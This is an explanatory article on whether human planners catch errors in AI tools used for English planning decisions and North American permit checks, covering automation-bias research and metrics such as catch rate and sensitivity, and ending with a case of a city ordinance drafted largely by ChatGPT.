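# Human oversight of AI-assisted urban planning decisions: automation bias and whether reviewers catch model errors

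## What does it mean for a planner to check an AI's work?

Human oversight of AI in urban planning means that a qualified person reviews an AI tool's output before a planning authority acts on it. This reviewer can accept, correct or reject the output. Authorities in England and North America now use such tools to look for missing documents, turn old maps into data, summarise letters from the public and draft assessments. Professional review is the usual answer to concerns about AI errors, but its value depends on how carefully the reviewer checks. The paperwork can look the same whether the reviewer read the output closely or skimmed it.

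### From application to decision

In England, someone who wants to build, extend or change the use of land applies to the local planning authority, usually the council. Staff first validate the application by checking that the forms, plans and supporting documents are all there. National rules set minimum requirements, and councils add their own checklists (*Update to the adopted Local Validation Checklist for Planning Applications*, 2025, a council decision record on the Open Council Network). After validation, the authority has 8 weeks to decide most applications and 13 weeks for major ones, unless the applicant agrees in writing to wait longer (*Determining a planning application*, government guidance).

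A planning officer employed by the authority then assesses the application. The officer looks up the relevant policies and the constraints on the site, such as whether it is in a conservation area or next to a watercourse. By law the decision must follow the development plan, the area's adopted set of planning policies, unless "material considerations" point the other way. These are any matters relevant to the use of land in the public interest. A fall in the value of the house next door does not count. Meanwhile, neighbours and expert bodies send in comments, normally within 21 days according to the companion guidance *Consultation and pre-decision matters*. The officer also needs to know the place, from a visit, photographs or earlier cases on the same plot.

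All of this ends up in the officer's report, which sets out the facts, policies and reasoning behind a recommendation to grant or refuse permission. In *The essentials*, the Local Government Association lists its contents as the proposal, the site and its history, the constraints, the policies, a summary of public comments, the replies of consultees, the analysis and the recommendation. It says the most critical part is where the officer uses professional judgement to decide how much weight each matter deserves. Courts mostly stay out of questions of weight, so nobody later in the process is likely to redo that judgement.

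The officer's report matters more when an authority grants permission than when it refuses, because the authority must state its full reasons on a refusal notice but no longer has to do so on an approval notice. Anyone who wants to know why permission was granted has to look in the papers behind the decision, chiefly the officer's report.

A committee of councillors or an officer with delegated powers makes the decision. Regulations of 2026 list types of application that must go to an officer and others that go to an officer unless they meet certain criteria. According to Bromley Council's *Delegated powers*, a case officer in the London borough summarises the facts, objections and policies, and a senior officer then considers the documents, site photographs and planning history before deciding. So a second person often reviews the case, but how much information they see varies. Simple cases,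 such as uncontentious householder applications to alter or extend a single home, are the most tempting to hand to software. For these applications, the Local Government Association advises against long reports, since even the applicant probably won't read them, and notes that some councils use tick-box forms.

### Four jobs for AI

AI tools now do four parts of this work, and each part tends to produce a different kind of error. The errors that matter are material errors, which, unlike clumsy phrasing, could change the decision or its conditions.

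Checking completeness means comparing the uploaded files with the authority's list of required documents. The typical mistake is to pass an application that lacks a required document, or to demand a survey that the project doesn't need. Usually this only delays the application, but it is more serious if the missing document would have revealed a problem and no one asks for it later.

Extracting data means reading dimensions, labels and boundaries from drawings, scans and maps. The typical mistake is missing a value. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* records complaints from several city staff that the permit-checking tool they were trying out failed to recognise text inside images. If a building's height appears only in such an image, every later step works without it.

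An AI summary of public comments can leave out the most important point. Planners already use software to gauge sentiment in comments, according to *The Ethical Concerns of Artificial Intelligence in Urban Planning* (Sanchez, Brenman and Ye, 2024). But under case law, the substance of an objection counts for more than the number of people who raise it. Suppose forty letters complain about parking and one includes evidence that the plans put a drain in the wrong place. A summary that ranks points by frequency will put parking first and may omit the drain. The Local Government Association warns that human officers can also miss a key point when there are many letters. Sanchez and colleagues point out that when some groups are missing from the data, they are missing from the output too. Even a perfect summary will therefore omit the views of people who never wrote in, and a planner cannot detect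 this by comparing the summary with the letters.

Drafting an assessment is the most ambitious of the four, and its typical error is a fluent sentence that applies the wrong test. In heritage cases, for instance, national policy distinguishes "substantial harm" from "less than substantial harm", and the difference affects how the officer may weigh the harm against the scheme's benefits. A draft that uses the wrong phrase still reads well. So does a draft that says "does not" instead of "does", or that includes a paragraph from a similar case nearby. The Local Government Association lists these last two errors among the slips human authors make.

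England's trials in 2025 and 2026, with tools such as Extract and PlanAssist, have gone well beyond completeness checks. The work needed for a proper check rises steeply across the four jobs, so reviewers are most tempted to skip the checks that matter most. A reviewer can confirm in a minute or two that a site plan is in the file. To verify a summary of two hundred letters, somebody has to go back to the letters, which is the work the tool was meant to save. To verify a drafted assessment, the officer has to form an independent view of the scheme and compare it with the draft.

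### The permit checkers of North America

Several North American cities already do the first job daily, or soon will, and have published figures. They check building permits, for which staff test plans against zoning rules and building codes. These checks have yes-or-no answers more often than the judgments involved in weighing an English planning application, so if human review of AI works anywhere in this field, it ought to work here.

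In Honolulu, applicants upload their plans to CivCheck, software that flags missing information and conflicts with the codes so that they can fix them before formally applying. This step has been required since 1 September 2026 for new construction, additions and alterations to one- and two-family homes. The department returns applications that skip this step, and plans that get through it carry a CivCheck watermark, according to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*. The department says CivCheck does not replace its own plan review.

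The city's reviewers also use the software. It shows them which regulations apply and suggests whether the plans comply, but the reviewer makes the final decision (Route Fifty, *How tech sped up Honolulu's housing permits*, 2025). A reviewer can therefore open plans that already bear the tool's watermark and see the same tool's suggestion that they comply.

Applications that went through CivCheck in early 2026 needed 7.7 corrections on average against 23.5 for others, went through 1.4 rounds of review instead of 3.4, and took 32.5 days instead of 73. These figures come from a performance report by the vendor, Clariti, and cover only 19 permits that used the tool and 17 that did not, according to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *City earns national AI 50 award for, innovative permit review technology*. The tool was still voluntary, so the 19 may have come from better-organised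 applicants. Wider comparisons of waiting times are also unreliable because in many cases the city has stopped counting the time that plans spend in prescreening, Newsday reported. *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* (Caires, 2026) found that applications have risen 34% since the city launched its new permit platform and that the backlog has grown.

Denver has bought the same tool. Its council approved a five-year, $4.6 million contract by ten votes to one, and the dissenter, Flor Alvidrez, cited doubts about reliability (Colorado Politics, *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract*, 2026). The city accepts about 37% of applications on the first round and wants to reach 80%. Staff will still do the final review. An official told a council committee that cities already using such tools had seen "99% alignment with reviewer expectations" and up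 to 70% less reviewer time (Colorado Politics, *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract*, 2026). The same article reports that the city's planning department had gone from 310 budgeted posts to 251 after a budget deficit.

These published figures can't establish that the software is accurate, because less careful review could produce the same results. A two-thirds fall in corrections could mean that the plans have improved or that reviewers look less hard at plans with a watermark. Agreement of 99% could mean that the software is nearly always right or that reviewers nearly always go along with it.

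In Los Angeles, owners rebuilding single-family homes after the January 2025 fires can upload their drawings to eCheck, a tool made by Archistar, and attach its report to their permit application (LA County, 2025). The tool checks features such as building height, footprint, room sizes and smoke alarms against the rules. It cannot yet handle structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. LA County's slide presentation, *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), lists "need for human review" on its agenda. Archistar's section says that some cities allow full approval by the software with zero technical reviews, so no human reviewer checks those plans.

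Seattle ran the most careful of these tests. CivCheck's staff loaded 29 applications that the city had already screened by hand for completeness, so the tool's findings could be compared with the city's. City staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejection, and the tool had been set up to look for 55 of them. It found 48 of those 55 (87%) and missed 7. It also flagged the need for a topographic survey in four cases where staff had used their discretion to waive one. One of these sites had steep slopes, which normally call for a survey, but staff knew that all the work was inside an existing basement.

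For the plan-review stage, city staff reviewed 57 applications in their normal way, then looked at the tool's results on 1,262 checks. The tool and the reviewers agreed on 91.7% of the checks. In 6.4%, the tool had passed something that the reviewer sent back for correction, and in 1.9% it had flagged something the reviewer approved. The City of Seattle labels the 6.4% "false positives", but these are the faults the tool missed. This order of work was good because the reviewers made up their own minds before they saw the tool's results.

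The same results also show how easily this can go wrong. Reviewers left feedback on 86 of the 1,262 checks, and the city treated the lack of feedback on the other 1,176 as implied agreement. If the percentages for disagreement refer to the same 1,262 checks, reviewers disagreed with the tool about 105 times. At least about 19 of those disagreements would then have been counted as agreement. Neither figure covers faults that both the tool and the staff missed, because the tool was judged against the staff's own findings.

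Seattle recommended a further pilot limited to checking completeness. Its staff had raised the concern that reviewers using a checklist might look only at the items on it. The vendor, Clariti, expects planners to catch the tool's mistakes. Its co-chief executive said that it is up to the planner to vet the information properly, Sequeira reports in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*.

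### Automation bias

Automation bias might stop the planner from checking the AI's work. It is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants and to check it too little. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe it as over-reliance that can persist despite contradictory information. The older definition by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, describes the mechanism more exactly, as people using the automated cue as a shortcut instead of actively seeking out and processing information.

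Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong automated advice despite available contrary evidence, as when an officer accepts a draft that places a house outside the conservation area although the map in the file shows it inside. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. The Seattle worry about checklists concerns errors of omission.

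The terms come from flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked on them with Kathleen Mosier and others, and describes them in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. In the main comparison, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, which took up most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map. There were 100 such events.

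Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, about 65%, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. The students did not report excessive trust in the aid. On average, they estimated that it was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility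 for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

Overall, though, the aid helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.7. A manager who looked only at total performance would have bought the system, with some justification, without noticing that it had created a kind of mistake that hardly existed before.

A second experiment is relevant to the English practice of having a senior officer sign off. Skitka gave 144 students a similar task, with 48 working alone and the rest in pairs where both members were responsible for monitoring. The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help, and neither did telling people in training that they must verify. Only explicit training about the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed,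 from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but it didn't change the number of omissions.

Professionals can also show automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes related trials in which airline pilots received a false engine-fire message on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

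How much of this applies to planning is uncertain. None of the participants were planners. The students had ten seconds to react to a gauge while working a joystick, whereas a planning officer has weeks and can open the file. But the students also had instruments they knew were perfectly accurate, a few centimetres from the wrong instruction. An officer checking a summary or an assessment has no such reference and has to dig for contrary evidence. The experiments show that people can have the right answer in front of them and still follow the machine, but they don't measure how often planners do this.

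### Measuring the check

Four rates help show whether planners catch an AI's errors. Error prevalence is the share of all the AI's outputs that contain a material error before review. The catch rate is the share of those faulty outputs that the reviewer corrects or rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. The unchanged-approval rate is the share of all outputs, faulty or sound, that the reviewer accepts without editing.

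The catch rate is the one everybody cares about, but on its own it is easy to inflate. A reviewer who rewrites every draft catches every error and might as well not have the AI. What we want to know is whether reviewers treat faulty drafts differently from sound ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with telling signals from noise, has a standard measure for this, called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"):

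d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 90% gives about 1.28, and 10% gives about −1.28. If reviewers change faulty and sound drafts equally often, the two terms cancel and d′ is zero, however many drafts they change. d′ increases as reviewers get better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones.

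Two hypothetical planning offices each receive 1,000 AI drafts, 100 of which contain a material error. In each office, reviewers pass 710 drafts unchanged and edit or reject the other 290.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts caught (of 100) | 90 | 30 |
| Sound drafts changed (of 900) | 200 | 260 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 22.2% | 28.9% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 2.05 | about 0.03 |
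| Drafts passed unchanged | 710 | 710 |
| Material errors left among those | 10 (1.4%) | 70 (9.9%) |

For office A, z(0.90) − z(0.222) is 1.28 + 0.76, or about 2.05 using the unrounded values. For office B, z(0.30) − z(0.289) is −0.52 + 0.56, or about 0.03. Office B's reviewers caught 30 of the 100 faulty drafts, only one more than the average if 290 drafts were picked at random for editing.

The reviewers in office B may well feel that they are doing their job. They have changed as many drafts as office A, and both offices approve 71% of drafts unchanged. A manager who saw only that rate would have no reason to prefer either office. But 10% of the drafts were faulty before review, and 9.9% of those that office B passes are faulty after it.

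The students in the flight simulator caught about 35% of the wrong instructions, a rate close to office B's, but they also responded correctly on about 94% of the events where the aid was right. If we count the remaining 6% as false alarms, their d′ is roughly 1.2. They could tell good advice from bad fairly well, but they leaned heavily towards doing what the aid said. In a planning office, a low catch rate could likewise come from reviewers who can't see the errors or from reviewers who are too ready to approve, and the two problems would need different remedies. Reviewers can also rely on the tool too little, rejecting or ignoring correct advice, and so lose whatever benefit it offered.

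The example simplifies by counting any edit to a faulty draft as a catch and any edit to a sound one as a false alarm. An officer who fixes a comma but leaves in a citation to the wrong policy hasn't caught the error. Similarly, an officer who improves the wording of a sound draft isn't raising a false alarm. A serious study would have to look at what each edit changed. It would also need a realistic share of faulty drafts, since 10% is only a round number and reviewers may behave differently when errors are rare.

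Any system that logs edits can supply the unchanged-approval rate, but the catch rate is harder to measure because somebody has to know which drafts were wrong. An authority can have a second officer assess a sample of cases from scratch without seeing the AI's version, much as Seattle's reviewers did before they opened CivCheck, though that officer will miss things too. Or it can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the drafts and count how many the reviewers correct.

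## What have England's trials shown about planners checking AI output?

The UK government has funded three AI tools that give English planning staff a draft to check. PlanAssist drafts assessments of householder applications, Extract turns old planning maps into digital data, and PlanAI summarises responses to public consultations. The reviewers are council staff doing their usual kind of work, so these trials are some of the most direct evidence on whether planners catch an AI's errors. The figures published so far include many on speed and, for Extract, good ones on the quality of the drafts, but none on what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch.

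### PlanAssist: drafting the assessment

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) pays for PlanAssist under an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British AI company Faculty, according to the UK government's June 2026 press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. The tool was called Augmented Planning Decisions until that autumn. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) explains that bidders had to build a working prototype, which planners and other experts judged. Trials began in May 2026 in Barnet, Camden and Dorset, three councils that had volunteered and gave the ministry a mix of planning environments and computer systems.

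PlanAssist goes through an application in roughly the order an officer would. It checks that the applicant has supplied all the documents and plans, looks up site constraints such as protected trees, and compares the proposal with local and national policies. It also searches the neighbours' letters for objections. Finally, according to OKdiario's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %*, a Spanish news article on the tool, it drafts a report with citations, which the officer can edit. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, a post on Google DeepMind's blog, add that the draft includes the reasoning and any proposed conditions.

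Maltby and Leow (2026), who both work for Faculty, describe the tool in *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*. It shows the officer a step-by-step analysis of whether the proposal complies with each policy, and the officer can click into each part to see the information behind it. The tool then recommends that the officer accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it. The officer can add to, amend or overrule the recommendation, and the tool records its work at every step. As Faculty describes it, the officer reads the tool's assessment before writing their own, whereas Seattle's reviewers finished their own assessments before they looked at their software's.

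Larter and Thacker write that officers "review every line the tool generates". Officers are supposed to do this, but the published results don't include how long they spent reading each report or how often they opened a source.

Clickable sources should help officers catch misquotations more than omissions or outdated evidence. An officer who opens a cited policy can see that the draft misquotes it, but if the tool missed that the house is in a conservation area, there is no source to open. Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), an architecture practice's guide for applicants, warns that a report with a missing constraint can look reassuringly complete. It also gives the example of an upper-floor window that appears in an early drawing but not in the revised design. A draft that still discusses the window could cite a genuine drawing, and the officer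 would have to notice that it was the old one.

The ministry's descriptions of the tool don't quite agree on how much of the judgement it drafts. MHCLG wrote in its June post that officers still balance the competing considerations, but the contract award notice lists "evaluating planning balance" and "decision reasoning" among the processes for AI to automate, Dezeen, a design magazine, reported. Both can be true if the officer weighs the case afresh and treats the draft as a second opinion, but an officer who just reads the finished argument and finds nothing wrong with it has left most of the balancing to the software. There may also be nobody later in the process to notice, because only officers can decide householder applications from 31 October 2026 (Thomson Snell & Passmore, *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions*, 2026).

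### Fifty-eight per cent faster, seventy per cent unchanged

On 30 October 2026, MHCLG announced that it would extend the trial from 3 councils to 15, and Google DeepMind published more details the next day. PlanAssist reduced householder assessment times by up to 58%, according to *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026). Officers approved more than 70% of its reports without changes, according to company figures cited by OKdiario.

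OKdiario points out that Google DeepMind describes the 58% time saving as "up to" 58% in one paragraph and as an average in another. If 58% was the best result, the average was lower. The figure covers only the officer's assessment work. As Urbanist Architecture notes, applications also wait for validation, consultation replies, revised drawings and final sign-off, so the applicant's wait won't shrink by the same percentage.

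The time that remains matters most for human oversight. Suppose an officer used to spend 100 minutes assessing a loft conversion. A 58% cut leaves 42 minutes to read the draft, open its sources, correct it and think about the case. That may be enough if most of the original 100 minutes went on searching through PDFs. But the time saving alone doesn't show that officers are checking the drafts, because an officer who stopped checking would also save time.

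Neither announcement gives the number of applications, how the savings were measured or how many errors the tool made, and according to OKdiario, nobody has published an independent evaluation. In June, MHCLG said that going beyond the next round of testing would depend on the evidence it gathered. It planned then to add 9 councils and has since added 12, so it was evidently satisfied with the results. Without the sample size, outsiders can't judge how precise the two published percentages are. If the 70% came from 20 reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, whereas with 2,000 reports the uncertainty would be about two percentage points either way.

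Even a precise figure would only be an unchanged-approval rate, which was the same for both offices in the earlier 1,000-draft example although one caught far more errors. It depends on error prevalence (*p*), the catch rate (*c*) and the false alarm rate (*f*):

unchanged-approval rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

The share of reports that officers leave unchanged can't be used on its own to work out how often the tool is wrong, how many of its errors officers catch, or how many sound reports they edit. A result of 70% could mean that the tool gets 30% of its reports wrong and officers correct all of them and change nothing else, so no errors survive. It could equally mean that the tool gets 10% of its reports wrong and officers catch none of these errors, but reword a third of the sound reports to suit their own style. In that case, 100 out of every 1,000 reports go forward with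 a material error.

Officers changed some of the reports, though fewer than 30%, so they were not approving everything on sight. They also found most of the drafts good enough to put their names to, which matters because the tool would be worthless if they had to rewrite everything. But they can't have corrected errors in more than 30% of the reports. If PlanAssist made material errors in more than 30% of reports, some certainly got through. If it made them less often, officers could have missed all of the errors or none.

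To find out, MHCLG could have second officers reassess a random sample of the unchanged reports without seeing the drafts. If they found no material errors in 300 reports, MHCLG could say with 95% confidence that the error rate among unchanged reports was below about 1%, provided that the second officers would have spotted any errors. England receives around 350,000 planning applications a year, nearly 70% of them from householders, so if every council used the tool, even a 1% error rate on householder applications would affect roughly 2,400 decisions a year.

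An officer who misreads a policy gets it wrong only in their own cases, but Urbanist Architecture warns that a tool's misreading could recur across a council's whole caseload. Officers who miss the error in one report might well miss it in later ones.

The next phase is a good chance to measure this. It will last 12 months and use live applications. The new councils, which will join in three groups, are Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. Because they start at different times, the ministry could compare councils that already have the tool with those still waiting for it, for example on how often applicants win appeals or how often officers miss a constraint. If the trials go well, the government wants to offer PlanAssist to all of England by the end of 2027, though councils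 won't have to use it.

Five of the 15 councils are London boroughs, and a sixth borough, Greenwich, has tested PlanAI. The London Assembly, which is elected to scrutinise the city's mayor, will continue investigating the use of AI in the capital's planning through its Planning and Regeneration Committee, according to its November press release, *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026). The committee could usefully ask the boroughs for the error counts that the ministry and Google DeepMind left out.

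Officers will probably come under more pressure to review quickly. The government's immediate aim is to halve the processing time for householder applications from eight weeks to four, and MHCLG's long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions". MHCLG promises in the same post that a human planning officer will always be involved, but near-instant processing seems to leave the officer no time to open the sources.

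### Extract: redrawing old maps

Extract is much better documented publicly. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team of AI specialists, built it with MHCLG and opened it to every council in England in June 2026. *Extract evaluation*, which i.AI published afterwards, describes the tool's accuracy in some detail. The developers were evaluating their own tool, but they published the size of the test, the pass mark and many failures.

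The tool handles three kinds of document. Conservation area documents show where special controls protect an area's character. Article 4 directions remove the right to make certain changes to a property without applying for permission. Tree preservation orders protect particular trees or groups of trees. Permission to build can depend on any of them, and many councils have them only on paper or as scans.

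A council employee uploads a scan and selects the document type. The software finds the map in the document, matches it to a modern digital map using place names and the shapes of roads and buildings, and traces the boundary or the trees. It converts the tracing into coordinates and also copies out text such as dates and tree species. This takes two minutes on average and occasionally ten.

The reviewer then compares the result with the original, which opens in a pop-up window, and can correct it with editing tools. The software takes them through each element in turn before they mark the record as complete. So reviewers of Extract's work can compare the output with an original document, which reviewers of a drafted assessment usually don't have.

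i.AI tested the drafts on 413 documents for which councils already had digital records. For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, a draft counted as good if its boundary overlapped the existing one by at least 80%. The measure of overlap, known as intersection over union, is the area inside both boundaries divided by the area inside either of them. For tree preservation orders, at least 80% of the trees and zones had to be close to the right place. A tree could be up to 10 metres out, and a zone needed an overlap of only 30%.

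| Document type | Documents | Estimated share of good drafts | Good in all three runs | Mixed | Poor in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 211 | 81–89% | 79% | 10% | 12% |
| Article 4 directions | 80 | 40–58% | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Tree preservation orders | 122 | 58–72% | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| All | 413 | 59–72% | 64% | 14% | 22% |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals for how well the tool would do on documents across England. It did best on conservation areas, largely because councils tend to have recent appraisals of them, with maps that resemble modern ones. Article 4 directions are often older and may cover open land with few landmarks.

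i.AI itself says that a good draft is not necessarily correct. The threshold was meant to identify drafts that need only minor edits. If the software drew a square conservation area, 500 metres on each side, perfectly but too far east, the overlap with the correct boundary would stay above 80% until the error reached about 55 metres. At 30 homes per hectare, a shift of that size would leave out around 80 homes that belong in the conservation area and bring in another 80 that don't. A reviewer could fix this in seconds by dragging the shape, but only if they noticed it. The evaluation includes a real example from Mains Farm in Upper Beeding, where the draft had the right shape but was slightly squashed and out of place, and still scored just above the threshold.

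Other failures were larger. The software failed on a map from Stoke-on-Trent because the map had no road names, addresses or council name. A map of the Regent's Canal conservation area in London showed two conservation areas along with several other coloured layers, and the software couldn't trace the right boundary. In a tree preservation order from Taverham in Norfolk, it merged two neighbouring groups of trees into one, and this draft also counted as good.

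The tool can produce different drafts from the same document, so i.AI ran the whole test set three times. The draft was good every time for 64% of documents, poor every time for 22%, and varied for 14%. (The text of the evaluation gives the last figure as around one in five, which is closer to the figures for Article 4 directions and tree preservation orders alone.) A reviewer who gets a poor draft might therefore benefit from running the tool again before redrawing anything. But agreement between runs is weak evidence that a draft is right, because 42% of the Article 4 directions came out poor all three times.

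For dates, i.AI checked both Extract and the earlier human work against the source documents. Extract gave the correct date of making for tree preservation orders in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for the existing records. It gave the correct date on which the council confirmed the order in 74% of cases, compared with 59%. Much of the difference arose because the existing records left available dates blank, omitting the making date in 27% of cases and the confirmation date in 9%. They also had the wrong confirmation date in 7% of cases, whereas Extract never got a date wrong when the document contained the right one.

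Extract's own date errors occurred when the document didn't contain the date it needed. It usually left the field blank, but in 2% of cases for the making date and 1% for the confirmation date, perhaps two or three orders out of 122, it entered another date from the same document. Such errors are awkward for a reviewer, who would find the date in the original and might assume it was correct.

For boundaries, i.AI treated the existing digital records as the correct answers, although people had drawn them by a process that it describes as laborious and prone to error. In the national data, 16% of records have no name and 26% have no start date. The test records often didn't list which development rights an Article 4 direction had removed, so i.AI had fewer examples to test. When the software and an old record disagree about a boundary, either could be wrong. In a few cases, Extract included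 trees or zones that were in the original order but missing from the existing record because someone had since felled the tree or removed the zone. One of the evaluation's stated questions was how Extract's accuracy compares with human performance, but it can answer this only for dates, because it used human work as the answer key for maps.

i.AI concluded that user review and correction is "essential to produce good quality records", which is surely right, since roughly a third of the drafts need more than minor edits. But it did not measure the quality of the records after review. It tested the drafts before anyone had corrected them. It also watched people review drafts and timed how long they took, but did not report how many errors were left when they marked the record as complete.

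When the draft was good, users reviewed and corrected it in 5 to 20 minutes. Creating a record by hand takes 15 minutes to two hours, and most take around 40 minutes. Five minutes should be plenty for a single house under an Article 4 direction. But some tree preservation orders cover several hundred trees, and a reviewer who spent 20 minutes on an order with 300 trees would have four seconds for each. People in a user test also probably took more care than they would on their fortieth record of the week.

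i.AI has no data on how long it takes to correct poor drafts, so it assumed that correction takes as long as starting from scratch, which it thinks is too pessimistic. It estimated that Extract would save 40–55% of the total time, or cut the work for a council with about 600 documents from 515 hours to 260. It has low confidence in these estimates because they come from a small number of users. The UK government press release later cited the 255-hour saving without that qualification. When the prime minister launched Extract in June 2025, the claimed saving was even larger, at three minutes per record compared with one to two hours by hand, according to Inside Housing's *Government will roll out new Google-powered AI tool*. Three minutes is about how long the software takes to produce a draft, so the comparison leaves out the time a person needs to check it.

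Errors in these records could affect later reviews, because other software can use a record once it is on the national data platform. An officer who checks a PlanAssist report against the digital map would find that they match, even if the map was 55 metres out. Only the paper original would reveal the mistake, and digitisation is meant to save people from having to consult it. i.AI estimates that England has 190,000 to 240,000 of these documents and that councils have published only 20–25% of them on the platform. The government intends to require councils to digitise and publish key planning documents by the end of 2027, according to Urbanist Architecture, so many reviewers will be working through maps against a deadline.

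### PlanAI: summarising what the public wrote

PlanAI is for consultations on planning policy, such as a council's local plan, not for neighbours' letters about a single extension. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves Cambridge and the surrounding district, developed it with the University of Liverpool. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes how the university trained a language model on 15 years of Cambridge's consultation data and key planning terms. The tool matches the parts of each submission to the relevant policy or chapter, then summarises all the comments on each one. It can also map the comments to show which areas sent few or none.

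In the first trial, PlanAI summarised three consultations on supplementary guidance in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. MHCLG writes that the trial also compared the quality of the summaries, and that the AI's reports gave clear breakdowns of themes and patterns. It does not report how many points the summaries left out or got wrong.

MHCLG then paid £45,000 for a wider test with Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. Officers checked whether the AI summaries properly captured the consultation responses. Some of the consultations had closed long before, so those councils already had records of how long the manual work had taken. These consultations could also have provided a strong test of accuracy, by comparing the AI's summaries with ones officers had written without it, but the ministry has published only the comparison of times. The average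 efficiency gain was around 90%, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

This is the only one of the three pilots with published examples of planning staff finding faults in an AI's work on their own consultations. Greenwich's team found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies, especially where the policies covered overlapping subjects. Some reports on themes also failed to distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that only a few had, until the developers adjusted the model's settings. So officers do catch errors, at least when they are testing a new tool and know that someone wants to hear about its faults.

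It remains unknown how many errors the planners caught, or how many there were in total. Both faults were also fairly easy to see. A planner who knows the local plan will notice a comment about bus routes filed under affordable housing, and anyone who wants to know how many people objected will notice that the report doesn't give the number. But an officer who starts from the summary and looks up its sources won't find a point that the summary left out.

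Greenwich had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and three months to process them and revise its plan. At a minute each, reading all the comments would take 50 hours. Reading a random sample of 300 would take five hours and give the council a decent estimate of how often the tool misfiled or dropped something, though it would miss most of the mistakes. MHCLG advises councils to plan for quality assurance and to treat the output as a very good first draft, but doesn't specify how many comments to check or what error rate to accept.

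The 90% gain also leaves out some of the work. In some of the councils, removing personal details, formatting the data and making several attempts took two to three weeks. Part of that time was spent getting the output right, so it counts as time spent on human oversight. A council that allows only 16 minutes will be tempted to skip that oversight.

A planning authority that submits AI summaries of consultation responses to the Planning Inspectorate, the national body that examines local plans and decides appeals, must also provide the originals, according to *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026), a law firm's commentary on guidance from September 2026. An inspector can therefore read the originals, and a resident who thinks the summary ignored their response can point to what they wrote.

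When people comment on Greater Cambridge's local plan online, a related tool immediately summarises each comment, and they can amend the summary before submitting it. They are better placed than anyone to notice if it misses their main point, and each person has only one summary to check. Respondents could also opt out of AI summaries, as about 5% did in the most recent local plan consultation, and officers analysed those responses by hand. MHCLG doesn't report how many of the others changed their summary. That number would give a rough count of the tool's errors, although some people will have submitted the summary without reading it.

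## Which errors have got past human review in planning?

England's trials have produced no published count of the errors that officers missed, so the known examples come from elsewhere. The most recent comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people whose council adopted laws that ChatGPT had largely written. Two older cases, forecasts of travel demand and a set of models for siting fire stations in New York, involve conventional computer models instead of AI, but professionals reviewed those results too, and we know what happened afterwards. These cases can show how errors get past reviewers, but not what share reviewers catch, because we only hear of the errors that somebody eventually found.

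### Kingsland's data center ordinance

Lee Spell, Kingsland's city manager since 2014, wanted rules for data centers because he had heard that one might be coming. On 23 December 2025 he gave ChatGPT regulations proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and told it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. In Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh found that ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the text that the council later passed. Hsieh had sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments. Most refused, were still searching or sent a few screenshots, but Spell handed over the whole history of his free account, 1,974 sessions. Kingsland is unusual in how much it disclosed, but other cities may well work the same way.

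The council approved the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026. Before the vote, one member praised the work and said they didn't know who had put it together.

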